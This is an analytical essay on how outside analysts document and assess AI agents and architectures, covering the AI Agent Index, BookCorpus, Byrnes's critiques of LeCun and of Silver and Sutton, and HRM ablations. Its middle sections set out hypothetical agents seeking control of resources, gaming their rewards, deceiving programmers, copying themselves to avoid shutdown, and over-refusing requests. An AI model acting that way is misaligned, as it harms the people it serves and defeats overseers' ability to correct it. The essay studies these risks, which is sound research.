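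They then used a language model, GPT-5.2, to look for errors. For each field of each agent, the model searched the web for primary sources and proposed a corrected entry with a confidence rating. An annotator compared this with the original entry and checked the sources by hand. The appendix on this procedure gives no count of the errors it caught. A count would help analysts who work alone judge how useful a language model is as a second reader, since they may have no other.

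Staufer and colleagues sent draft entries to the companies on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January 2026 to reply, a period that included Christmas and New Year. They report that 23% responded in some form, and that only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. The 30 agents come from 22 companies, so 23% could mean either five companies or seven agents. The team says the response was better for the 2024 edition, which included more agents from academic groups.

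Annotators wrote "none found" for missing public information, "none" for a confirmed absence and "not applicable" for a field that didn't fit the agent. Their instructions also included "unsure", for information that might exist somewhere. The instructions told them to use "none found" only when they were confident that the information didn't exist, but the main text defines it as finding nothing public. The main text's definition is safer, since outsiders can rarely be confident that information doesn't exist.

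The annotators found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps were much more common in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and impact, where 135 of 240 entries, or 56%, had no public information. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 the team found no information about third-party testing. The proportion of missing safety information varied by type of product:

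| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields without public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in one each.

The Index also shows why a description should identify who controls each component. Most of the agents use a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, often made by a different company from the one that built the agent. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the software around them, and business customers fill in templates that tell the agent what to do. None of the three can see everything the others contribute. An analyst who attributed the whole design to HubSpot would send some questions about risk to the wrong company.

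The Index has important limits as a guide to architecture because it mostly describes products rather than their internal design. The annotators tried some demos but ran no experiments, so the entries mostly record what developers say about their products. Seven of the 30 agents have an open-source framework, but even for open-source agents the annotators read documentation and readme files and did not analyse the code. This approach was reasonable for covering 30 products.

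The Index entry for Claude Code describes the agent's memory as "hierarchical markdown memory", meaning layered text files, and lists its possible actions as using the file system, terminal commands and a standard connection to outside tools. Barbaste and colleagues, working from the source code, counted 43 tools and found that Claude Code won't run a tool at the same time as others unless the developers have marked that as safe. The Index entry is enough for comparing products, but an analyst working out how the agent might fail would need the kind of detail that Barbaste and colleagues give.

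Some entries would also benefit from separating statements from inferences. The entry on whether Claude Code tells people that it is an AI cites Anthropic's ban on using Claude to impersonate a human, but its claim that deployments must not hide what they are is an inference from that ban. The ban is a rule for customers, and the entry doesn't establish what the program does by default.

The sources attached to each entry let readers catch problems. Staufer and colleagues list Claude Code among four agents with their own system cards, but its entry cites the card for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two agents with their own cards. A reader can follow the citation and decide which count to use.

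The Index describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and many will have changed since. Its website keeps old evidence available. The page on Claude Code, for example, has archived copies beside its source links. The Index is difficult to compare with the AI Agent Index for 2024, because that edition covered 67 systems in less depth and only nine fields carried over unchanged.

### BookCorpus

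Outsiders can learn much more when they have the system or dataset itself. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) documents BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT gathered from the website Smashwords. Google used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. BookCorpus is a dataset, not an architecture, but it presented the same problem, because many people relied on it and its makers had published only a short description and six summary statistics.

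Bandy and Vincent documented BookCorpus by working through a datasheet, a standard list of questions about datasets that Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed. The makers of BookCorpus no longer offered it for download, but the files were still on their website. Bandy and Vincent got them through a security vulnerability, which they reported. One part of the download contained 984,846,357 words, exactly the number in the original paper, so they probably had the original dataset or something very close to it.

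The makers had reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found 7,185 different ones, because 2,930 books appeared more than once. They identified possible duplicates by file name, compared the contents with a standard program and inspected the five exceptions by hand. They also found 98 empty files. The makers had said they included only books of more than 20,000 words, but 655 files were shorter, and many were probably incomplete.

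The books in BookCorpus contained copyright notices that the dataset's makers hadn't mentioned. A statement that the book "may not be redistributed to others for commercial or non-commercial purposes" appeared 111 times. Romance made up 26% of BookCorpus, compared with 16% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. The makers had published the number of romance novels but hadn't compared it with Smashwords as a whole.

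The datasheet also records what Bandy and Vincent couldn't establish. They answered "unknown" when asked who collected the data and over what period, and "likely no" when asked about ethical review, because the original paper doesn't mention one. They answered "likely yes" when asked whether anyone had cleaned the text, and explained that they inferred this because somebody seemed to have removed the opening and closing pages from some of the books.

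Their main uncertainty was whether Google had trained BERT on the same version of the files. Some of the empty files might have been books that the makers removed later. The count of duplicates is therefore reliable for the files they examined, but somewhat less reliable for BERT's training data.

They also estimated how many authors had contributed to BookCorpus. On Smashwords, 29,272 authors had written 65,556 free books, and applying the same ratio to BookCorpus gave about 3,490 authors. They printed the calculation, so readers can see that it used 7,815 books instead of 7,185. The correct estimate is about 3,210.

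## Reasoning from a design to its risks

To identify an architecture's risks from its description, the analyst has to work out what a capable system would do to achieve its objective, and whether people would object. For a design that exists only on paper, every step of this analysis is an argument that readers need to be able to check.

Steven Byrnes has published two analyses of this kind. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) examined an architecture that Yann LeCun had proposed. In 2025 he did the same for the agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind. Both times he found only a few sentences or paragraphs about what would make the machine behave well, so he had to guess how the designers might fill in the details. He tells readers which parts are his guesses.

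### LeCun's architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, set out a plan for machines that learn about the world largely by watching it, as babies do. He worked at Meta and New York University at the time, and he called the document a position paper expressing his "vision". The architecture has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
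- The world model predicts how that state would change if the agent took a given action.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The cost module gives each state a number, its "energy", which measures the agent's discomfort.
- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules for the task at hand.

In routine situations the actor can go straight from a perceived state to an action. In harder ones, the agent plans. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up their energy. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total. Once the actor has found a low-energy sequence, the agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

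The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which scores how bad the current state is. TC is the critic, a network that learns to predict how high the intrinsic cost will be later. In the simplest version, the critic takes a state from memory, predicts the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and is trained to reduce its squared error. A robot with a full battery in the middle of a desert would have a low intrinsic cost, but a well-trained critic would predict a high one later.

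Each part is a weighted sum of smaller terms. For the intrinsic cost, there is one term for each basic drive:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

The configurator sets the weights, u₁ to uₖ, on the terms of the intrinsic cost so that the agent can concentrate on different things at different times. LeCun keeps the terms themselves fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", and he writes that the module's design "determines the nature of the agent's behavior". An analyst who wants to know what the agent would pursue should therefore start with the intrinsic cost.

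### What LeCun specifies and what he leaves open

LeCun suggests many possible drives. Energy would be low when the robot has a full power supply, stands up or meets a new situation, and high when it is near a fire or holding a dangerous tool. The social drives would include seeking people's company, enjoying their praise, feeling good when they are joyful and "finding their pain unpleasant".

He gives no code or equation for any of these. This hardly matters for the battery, because a sensor can measure its charge. Joy has no such sensor, so somebody has to decide what counts as joy, how the module would detect it, and how much it should weigh against a flat battery.

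Byrnes tried to copy everything specific LeCun wrote about the intrinsic cost so that readers could check his interpretation. This is good practice, but he missed a passage. When discussing the configurator, LeCun warns that complex changes to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a source of discomfort for the agent. LeCun evidently had some fixed prohibitions in mind as well as friendly drives.

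LeCun doesn't answer Byrnes in the missing passage, because he doesn't explain what the guardrails would be or how anyone would write them. The passage does raise another problem, which is that even an immutable guardrail would have almost no effect if the configurator gave it a weight close to zero. LeCun's remedy is to keep the configurator's influence simple. A minimum weight for each guardrail would also be easy to add.

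### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes's first argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to want the same few things. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has resources and can stop people from changing its goals. Byrnes cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a robot can't fetch the coffee when it's dead.

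He applies this to three of the drives on LeCun's list. If a robot dislikes a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them into it or, better still, to make sure it can recharge without permission. If it dislikes damage, it has a reason to control anyone who might damage it. If it enjoys new situations and expects people to offer it too few, it has a reason to find some itself.

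This leads to danger only if the agent plans far enough ahead to benefit from control and its world model represents people as possible obstacles. LeCun wants both abilities. He proposes planning over several time scales, and he notes that the world is especially hard to predict when it contains other intelligent agents. The agent also needs some way to gain control, which depends on where people deploy it. An agent with a bank account and an internet connection has many more options than a robot arm bolted to a factory floor.

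Finally, the argument assumes that nothing else in the cost module assigns seizing control a cost high enough to deter the system. LeCun would presumably dispute this premise, since the social drives and guardrails he proposes are meant to assign high costs to harmful plans.

LeCun had already rejected a related worry in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. That's true of his architecture, which has no term for power. But Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on one, because the robot would seek control of its charger to avoid running out of charge later.

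Byrnes considers two replies. The first is that the designers could simply remove hunger, pain and curiosity. He answers that curiosity may be essential for learning, and that useful goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. The second is that people could treat the machines well, since plenty of humans get hungry and curious and are still lovely colleagues. He answers that those humans also care about kindness and following norms, and that someone without such motives may cooperate only while it benefits them.

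His answer about useful goals is convincing for open-ended projects but less so for small ones. A robot that only has to clear one table gains very little from securing its power supply. However, LeCun's agent also has to minimise its intrinsic cost "over the long run", and a drive like hunger is never permanently satisfied. A designer could avoid the argument by giving the agent short tasks and no permanent drives, but the machine would be much less autonomous.

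### Scoring kindness

Everything now depends on the social drives. Byrnes had only LeCun's phrases to work with, so he built the version that seemed most plausible to him and invited LeCun to correct it. It would work like this:

1. The designers record video from the robot while it does whatever it does at first, such as flailing around.
2. They pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are joyful, whether it is in human company, whether a human is praising it, and whether a human is in pain.
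3. They combine the five ratings into one score, with positive weights for the first four and a negative weight for pain.
4. They train a neural network to predict this score from any frame.
5. They freeze the network and put it into the intrinsic cost, so that a high score makes the robot more comfortable.

Byrnes then imagines that the AI straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. They are delirious and keep thanking it. He gives this scene 10 on each of the four positive questions and 0 for pain. He doesn't specify the weights, so the table below uses +1 for each positive question and −1 for pain. It compares the scene with plausible ratings for an ordinary helpful conversation.

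| Question | Weight | Drugged people praising the machine | Ordinary helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with humans | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Nearby humans joyful | +1 | 10 | 6 |
| In human company | +1 | 10 | 10 |
| Receiving praise | +1 | 10 | 4 |
| Human in pain | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 29 |

(On a scale that starts at 1, the lowest rating for pain would be 1, which would reduce the first total to 39.)

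The designers couldn't fix this by changing the weights. The drugged scene scores at least as well as the conversation on every question. Its lead is four times the weight on joy, plus six times the weight on praise, plus the size of the weight on pain, which is positive for any weights with the right signs. The designers would need to add another question, perhaps whether the people in the frame are free to leave. Raters would have to judge this from a picture, and the AI might then score well with people who are free to leave but stay because it has lied to them.

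A high score doesn't prove that the AI would try to bring the scene about. Byrnes points out that he isn't trying to get heroin either, although it would presumably feel wonderful. The planner might never generate a plan with the beds and drips, or the critic might give it a low score. He guesses that something of this general kind would be pretty likely, but he claims more firmly that nobody has given a strong reason to expect otherwise.

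In the comments, Byrnes went further and wrote that LeCun's vague proposal would "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill us. The scoring example supports a weaker claim, that this version of the score differs badly from what the designers want. To reach his conclusion about killing, Byrnes also needs the argument about control and an agent capable enough to act on it.

One commenter suggested a better target, namely how people today would judge an outcome if they were properly informed and not manipulated. Byrnes agreed that LeCun's wording could easily be improved. The remaining difficulty is that an AI might understand those judgments and still not care about them.

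### Unfamiliar inputs

Two parts of Byrnes's version of the design have to apply what they have learned to new situations. The scorer learns from early footage but has to evaluate everything the robot ever sees, and the critic learns from past costs but has to evaluate plans unlike anything the robot has done. Neural networks are often bad at such out-of-distribution generalisation.

The agent looks for low costs, and a mistake by the scorer can look like one, so occasional mistakes matter more than they might if the agent came across them by chance. Byrnes imagines that the AI enjoys films of happy people because they set off the scorer. It starts making its own films and discovers that certain strange textures set off the scorer even more. The films become harmful when somebody wants to turn them off.

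The critic has a similar weakness. Suppose it badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a million. A planner that considers ten plans will almost never find one of these, but a planner that considers ten million will find about ten. It will probably choose one of them, because their estimated costs are unusually low. A more thorough search therefore helps the agent find clever solutions, but also makes it more likely to find plans that the critic has misjudged.

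Neural networks are known to misjudge inputs designed to fool them. It's less certain that LeCun's agent would find such inputs by itself. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that the actor can calculate which small changes to a plan would lower its cost. Researchers often use the same kind of calculation to fool image classifiers. However, they can change any pixel directly, while a robot has to change the world and then look at it, which should make the search harder.

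A commenter found a mistake in Byrnes's reconstruction. The intrinsic cost would receive the state of the world as represented by the perception module or the world model, not video frames, as LeCun states in a passage Byrnes had quoted. Byrnes replied that he had thought of this but wasn't sure, and hadn't wanted to pursue every possible interpretation. He thought the change might make the scorer's problem less severe but wouldn't affect the critic's.

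The correction also creates new difficulties. The raters would have to label the AI's internal representations, which people can't easily read. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the AI is representing. The representations also change as the AI learns, while the scorer has to stay fixed, so its scores might eventually be based on what the representations used to mean. This last problem seems a better objection than the beds and drips, because it follows from a fixed intrinsic cost and a world model that learns, both of which LeCun did specify.

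Byrnes mentions two possible solutions. The designers could penalise plans that are too unfamiliar, but the obvious ways of doing this would also stop the AI from learning and inventing things. Or researchers could learn to read the critic directly and check what the agent wants, without relying on a perfect score.

He doesn't discuss another possibility, that the agent might pick up its values from people through the critic. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) describe changes in the critic as modelling the influence of culture, norms and other people. LeCun's 2022 paper also mentions imitation learning, in which an agent watches experts, infers their objective and adds it to its critic.

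A critic that only predicts intrinsic cost would learn to avoid breaking a norm when breaking it leads to trouble for the agent, which isn't the same as caring about the norm. An objective inferred from experts might do better, although it would still have to cover situations that no expert had shown it. Byrnes should probably have included such an objective in the most plausible version of the design.

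### Leventov's modification

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov proposed adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design, in which a hierarchical system called H-JEPA would learn to predict the world. The controller would track how much the social drives contribute to each plan and how much instrumental ones do, such as saving power and gaining resources.

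The normal balance would depend on the kind of plan. When a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to look for a knife, it is fine for energy use to dominate. When it plans its whole day, the happiness of the people around it should usually count for more than its battery. If a plan for the day relied unusually heavily on instrumental drives, or if the robot met a completely new situation, the controller would interrupt. The configurator would then adjust the actor to try to make its plans friendlier.

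This could help with hunger and curiosity, because a plan to seize the charger would stand out. It would help much less with the scorer. The drugged people in Byrnes's example satisfy the social drives almost perfectly, so the balance between drives would look excellent. The controller might detect that the scene was new, but the actor would then search for plans with a better social score and find none.

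Leventov admitted that his controller guarantees nothing, since it could fail or the robot could tamper with it, but said that other practical approaches offer no guarantee either. He suggested giving the critic separate components to check whether a plan follows the principles of ethics, physics, game theory and other subjects, and conceded that humans don't agree on these. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov responded with another article, proposing to train the agent on the outputs of a language model used as an example.

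In the comments on Byrnes's post, Leventov also suggested a way to handle the changing representations. Developers could hold the higher levels of the world model nearly constant between versions, perhaps for five years at a time, so that the scorer and the humans could keep up. That would deal with the problem, but few companies would want to sell a system whose learning was so limited.

### Whether a vision paper needs the details

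Byrnes expected readers to object that he was asking too much of a vision paper. On this view, every module in LeCun's design is only sketched, LeCun had asked for feedback and Byrnes was giving it, and the intrinsic cost is one more thing to work out later.

Byrnes replies with an analogy. Suppose biologists proposed to create a new intelligent species and spent a few sentences on whether it would care about humans. Most people would want them to stop until they had an answer. There may not be one, because for all anyone knows, human kindness depends on growing up with a human body among other humans. Even if there is an answer, finding it could take a long time, and by then somebody may have published instructions for building a capable machine that doesn't care about people.

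The objection is right that nobody should expect working code from a position paper. But LeCun includes a section on what is missing from his model, and the intrinsic cost isn't in it. He lists how to train the model on video, how the actor should search and how the memory should work, and he calls the configurator "the most mysterious" part. This suggests that he either considered the intrinsic cost a smaller problem or hadn't thought about it much.

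Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Humans are sometimes nice, so some mechanism in the brain must produce the motivation. He guesses that the human counterpart of the intrinsic cost would fit into hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are.

Byrnes invited LeCun to reply. No comment under the post is recognisably LeCun's, but that isn't enough to record "none found", because he often argues about AI risk on social media and could have replied there.

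### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In Silver and Sutton's design, a neural network would set the agents' rewards using what they call grounded signals, which are measurements of the world such as profits or exam results. Users could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adapt. In a passage that Byrnes quotes at length, Silver and Sutton write that this would help to "identify and correct any misalignment".

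They describe the design as optimisation on two levels. At the top level, the system tries to please the user by choosing which signals to reward, and at the bottom level, the agent tries to maximise that reward. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a lot of independent learning.

Byrnes first considers the design without the feedback. If the user wants to get fitter and the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes hours of sleep, it could drug the user. If the user wants to learn Spanish over five years, it could make copies of itself to earn or steal money for tutors, or bribe whoever runs the exam. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent does what the reward function specifies rather than what the designer wanted.

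Feedback would help with the paint shaker, since the user would notice and complain. Silver made this case for feedback on Google DeepMind's podcast, where he discussed the thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips covers the world with them. He argued that a system that responded to human distress would change course as soon as it started making too many. He also said, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers."

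Byrnes replies that feedback is another signal the agent can game. The agent could force people to say they are happy, or change them so that they show more signs of happiness.

He then tries to reconstruct the two-level system in more detail, starting with two buttons marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses the button presses to choose weights for, say, 100 signals, and the main agent maximises the weighted total. He argues that if every possible set of weights leads to dangerous behaviour, a sophisticated way of choosing between them doesn't help.

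Byrnes gives several examples of dangerous weights and invites anyone to write down a reward function so that he can explain how to game it. This exercise is useful, but it hasn't shown that every set of weights is dangerous, because nobody can test every combination. The system would also keep changing the weights as people pressed the buttons. For a feedback system, the more important premise is that at some point people will no longer be able to correct the agent.

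### When correction stops working

Programmers routinely correct reinforcement learning agents. They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like its behavior, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes gives the example of a boat in the video game *Coast Runners* that learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Its programmers could instead reward it for passing waypoints along the course.

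Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and expects it to work well for some time. LeCun is similarly confident in gradual improvement. He has argued on Twitter that nobody simply solves safety for turbojets or cars either, and that engineers make them reliable by refining them continuously.

The difference, according to Byrnes, is that a turbojet doesn't plan around its engineers. His argument has four premises:

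1. Training produces an agent with a goal that its programmers didn't intend.
2. The agent understands that they would switch it off or change it if they knew.
3. It can make a plan that prevents this, for example by behaving well while it gathers resources and copies itself elsewhere.
4. The programmers don't notice, or can't stop it in time.

The need to debug agents is plenty of evidence that they end up with unintended goals, but it's less clear that such a goal would survive years of debugging. Byrnes thinks that programmers would mostly remove the visible symptoms. If an agent tried to hide something and failed, they would retrain it until the attempts stopped, then believe they had fixed the problem. That is a prediction about how companies behave, which an analyst can't derive from the architecture.

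Building an agent that understands its programmers' intentions doesn't require a further breakthrough. An agent capable of running a company would know that people can switch computers off. Byrnes compares planning around that possibility to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. But an agent also needs an opportunity to carry out its plan, which depends on security as well as intelligence. However well it plans, it can't copy itself to another computer if it has no connection to one.

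The hardest premise to judge is whether programmers would notice in time. One commenter, speaking for Silver, suggested that engineers would iterate many times before an agent could do anything catastrophic. Others favour AI control, which means limiting what an AI can do in case it has bad intentions. Byrnes accepts that strong security could delay a disaster, but thinks it's a bad plan to rely on containing hostile agents that keep getting more capable.

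He also expects the change from useful product to serious threat to happen "rather sharply", but he gives less support for this than for the rest of his argument. If agents become deceptive gradually, there should be a period when they try to deceive and do it badly. Programmers who investigated those failures instead of just training them away would have a reasonable chance of learning something.

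Another commenter argued that specification gaming would hold the agents back. An AI rewarded for scientific papers that look good would write ones that look good but don't work, so companies would have to solve specification gaming before they could build anything dangerous. Byrnes replied that people could give the AI a reward button and press it only when they were sure the AI had succeeded. For example, if the task were to make a billion dollars, they could wait until the money was in the bank.

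This would work until the AI could take control of the button. Byrnes thinks it wouldn't work for safety research, because people often find wrong arguments convincing. His reply seems right for tasks whose results are easy to check, if the agent can learn from very rare rewards. He considers that ability necessary for AGI, but nobody has invented an algorithm that has it to the degree he describes.

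Designers could instead limit agents to short-term rewards, such as improving the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might remove the incentive for elaborate schemes, but it would also remove long-term planning, which Silver and Sutton present as a main attraction. The two also welcome strategies that work even though humans don't understand them. Other researchers at Google DeepMind have studied MONA, a training method designed to avoid such strategies.

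### Whether an agent's values form early

A commenter thought AI researchers might reasonably object to Byrnes's examples of manipulation. While an agent's values are forming, it is too weak to force anyone to praise it, and clumsy attempts would bring negative feedback, so it might learn that manipulating people is bad before it becomes good at it.

Byrnes compared this to expecting that a chess program will never discover the queen sacrifice once it has learned not to lose its queen. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero kept exploring and learned when sacrifices work. Humans 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, but their descendants invented and enjoy both, because both things strongly trigger rewards that the human brain already had.

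The commenter, who wasn't defending Silver and Sutton, expected the agent to learn some complicated stand-in for reward, which would then lead to very strange behaviour in new situations. Byrnes thinks this usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning, because the agent tries something, gets less reward than it predicted and adjusts.

He makes exceptions for actions that can't be undone, such as an agent editing its own reward function, and for experiences the agent deliberately avoids. For example, some people refuse an addictive drug because they have learned to dislike the idea of taking it. Their brains would reward them for taking the drug, but they never try it, so they never get the reward that could change their minds.

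That exception gives the commenter's objection more support than Byrnes allows. An agent that learned early to value honest feedback might refuse to manipulate people, the way a person refuses heroin. But it could protect a harmful value just as well if it had learned that early instead. Researchers could study whether early values last by making manipulation impossible for a small agent at first and then allowing it.

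Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April 2025, a day after the post appeared, and Byrnes responded in a thread. The post links to no reply from Silver. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton had asked why people were already worried about AIs that "don't even exist yet." Byrnes pointed out that Silver and Sutton's chapter is also about agents that don't exist, and that it reasons about them from their algorithms. If that is a sound way to predict the agents' abilities, it should also work for predicting their goals.

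Later that year Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI was exaggerated and that people who benefit from it were stirring it up, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His claim about the critics' motives has no bearing on whether an agent could game its reward.

### AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence

Both research programmes now have companies with about a billion dollars each. LeCun co-founded AMI Labs, and Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence. When LeCun wrote his paper in 2022, he expected that making the design work would probably take many years. That expectation made it easier to leave the intrinsic cost for later, but it is a weaker excuse now.

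AMI Labs promises on its website systems that are "controllable and safe", and agents that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". It hopes to sell them for industrial process control, robotics, healthcare and other uses where safety matters.

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun (2026) presented the 2022 architecture as the company's long-term vision. The slides show a planner that looks for actions to complete a task while "guardrail objectives" enforce safety constraints. Guardrails appear at more than one step of a plan, and at both levels when the planner divides a big task, such as getting from New York to Paris, into smaller ones. The slides don't explain how to write a guardrail.

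For some of AMI Labs' intended customers, that may not be very difficult. A chemical plant has sensors for temperature and pressure, and its engineers know the safe limits. A guardrail against deceiving or coercing people would be harder. The system would have to recognise deception in its own predictions, probably with a learned component, which would have the same problems as Byrnes's scorer. The world model could also mispredict a plan's results, and a planner that searches hard enough may find a plan that breaks the guardrail in reality but not in the prediction.

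The slides mention tasks and guardrails but not hunger, pain or curiosity. Byrnes's argument about seeking control is much weaker if AMI Labs has dropped the permanent drives and gives its agents limited tasks, but it still applies if the drives remain part of the long-term plan.

LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. His company is therefore taking a very different approach from Silver's. The difference matters less to Byrnes, who counts LeCun's design as a kind of reinforcement learning and worries mainly about a planner that searches for whatever its cost function rates highly.

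Parts of the design already run, including DINO-WM, a world model in LeCun's slides that robots can plan with. The planner searches for actions that reduce the distance between the predicted state and a target state. That distance is a far simpler cost function than one that has to recognise joy or pain, so success with it is evidence about planning, but not about whether the social drives would work.

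The closest thing to a safety plan from Ineffable Intelligence's founder is the podcast interview Silver gave while still at Google DeepMind. He thought that systems that adapt to human feedback might be safer than today's, but that getting this right would take "an enormous amount of research". These earlier remarks are not company policy, but an outside analyst can use them to decide what to look for in the company's publications: a reward function written out in full, a definition of what counts as user feedback, and a test of whether the agent tries to interfere with that feedback.

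## Testing the analysis on a running system

Once a design exists as a working system, an outside analyst can test arguments about it by turning them into predictions that an experiment could prove wrong. Byrnes, for example, argued that a more thorough search would find more plans whose costs the critic in LeCun's architecture had badly underestimated. Someone with the code and weights of a small planning agent could let it consider ten plans, then a thousand, then a million, and each time compare the chosen plan's predicted cost with its actual cost. If Byrnes is right, the gap should grow as the agent considers more plans. If it doesn't, his argument needs revising, at least for agents of that kind.

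### What each kind of access can settle

| Access | What a tester can do | What the results can support or refute | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface only | Send inputs and record outputs | A claim that the system never does something harmful, or can't | Whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter |
| Weights | Run the model without the company's filters, read its internal values, retrain it | Claims about what the model can do once somebody removes its safety training | Which part of the training produced a behaviour; how the company's own service behaves |
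| Weights, code and training data | Replace a component and retrain, search the data, compare stages of training | Claims about what a component or a training stage contributes | Whether the result holds for a much larger system |

A tester who can only query a model through its interface can refute the claim that it never gives harmful answers by finding a single one. Harmless answers are weaker evidence that the claim is true. If the tester draws *n* inputs at random and sees no failures, the true failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 harmless answers, the model could still fail in one of every 1,000 conversations, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million conversations daily.

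The calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who choose their inputs carefully and can keep trying. If each attempt to get round a model's safety training has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is about 87%. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that success rates also depend on who or what grades the answers and which defences are switched on. They cite an earlier review of 445 articles on benchmarks (the standard tests for AI models), which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

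Showing from outside that a model can't do something is harder, because the model may have refused or the tester may have asked badly. Access to the weights helps with the first problem, because a tester can remove the refusals and try again. It also lets researchers look for internal signs of a behaviour, although a failed search may be the fault of the method. Researchers studying Apertus, a Swiss language model, trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's internal values when it was making things up. The classifier worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 but failed on Apertus, because the numbers inside Apertus grow roughly a hundredfold towards its deeper layers. Once the researchers corrected for this, the classifier scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

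The developers of Apertus 1.5 also released the training data, the code and copies of the model saved at several stages of training, so outsiders can find out when a behaviour appeared. In *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report how often each copy refused requests that look harmful but mostly aren't. The smaller model refused 3.6% after its first round of fine-tuning and 7.6% after reinforcement learning. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, it refused 79%, and the finished model refused 81.5%. Some of the requests deserved a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the final figure. Somebody with only the finished model would have seen that it was overcautious but could only have guessed which stage made it so.

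### Which part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mattered

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI lab in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a design they described as inspired by the brain. It has a slow "planner" module and a fast "worker" module, which take turns updating a shared internal state until they settle on an answer. The model has only 27 million parameters, but the paper reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out from a few examples how to turn one coloured grid into another. Posts about it on X drew more than four million views.

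ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on tasks that are not available online and published the results in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from 41% to 32% isn't good evidence that Sapient exaggerated, because with only 100 tasks chance alone could move the score by about nine points either way, and nobody had checked that the public and hidden tasks were equally difficult. ARC Prize called 32% impressive for such a small model but didn't consider 2% meaningful progress.

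To find out why HRM worked, Konstantin Schürholt of the AI lab Ndea ran a series of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see what it contributed. He tested the two modules, the training data and an "outer loop", in which the model feeds its draft answer back into itself and determines whether to improve it or stop.

| Change to HRM | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Score within about 5 points of HRM's |
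| Allow one round of refinement in training instead of none | Up 13 points |
| Allow up to eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train with up to 16 passes but use only one when answering | More than 15 points better than training with one |
| Train only on the 400 tasks that the test draws on | 31%, compared with 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Close to the best score |

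The planner and worker, which gave the model its name and most of its publicity, made little difference. The outer loop, which got relatively little attention in the paper, had a large effect, mainly by improving training. Even the five-point advantage over the transformer may not come from the hierarchy, because HRM used more computing power and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings.

Schürholt's work also showed that HRM doesn't see a puzzle's worked examples when it answers. It receives only the input grid and a label identifying the puzzle, and it must have learned during training what that label means, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it has never seen. ARC Prize didn't test HRM without the label, but *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested a related model with a blank or random label and found that its accuracy fell to zero.

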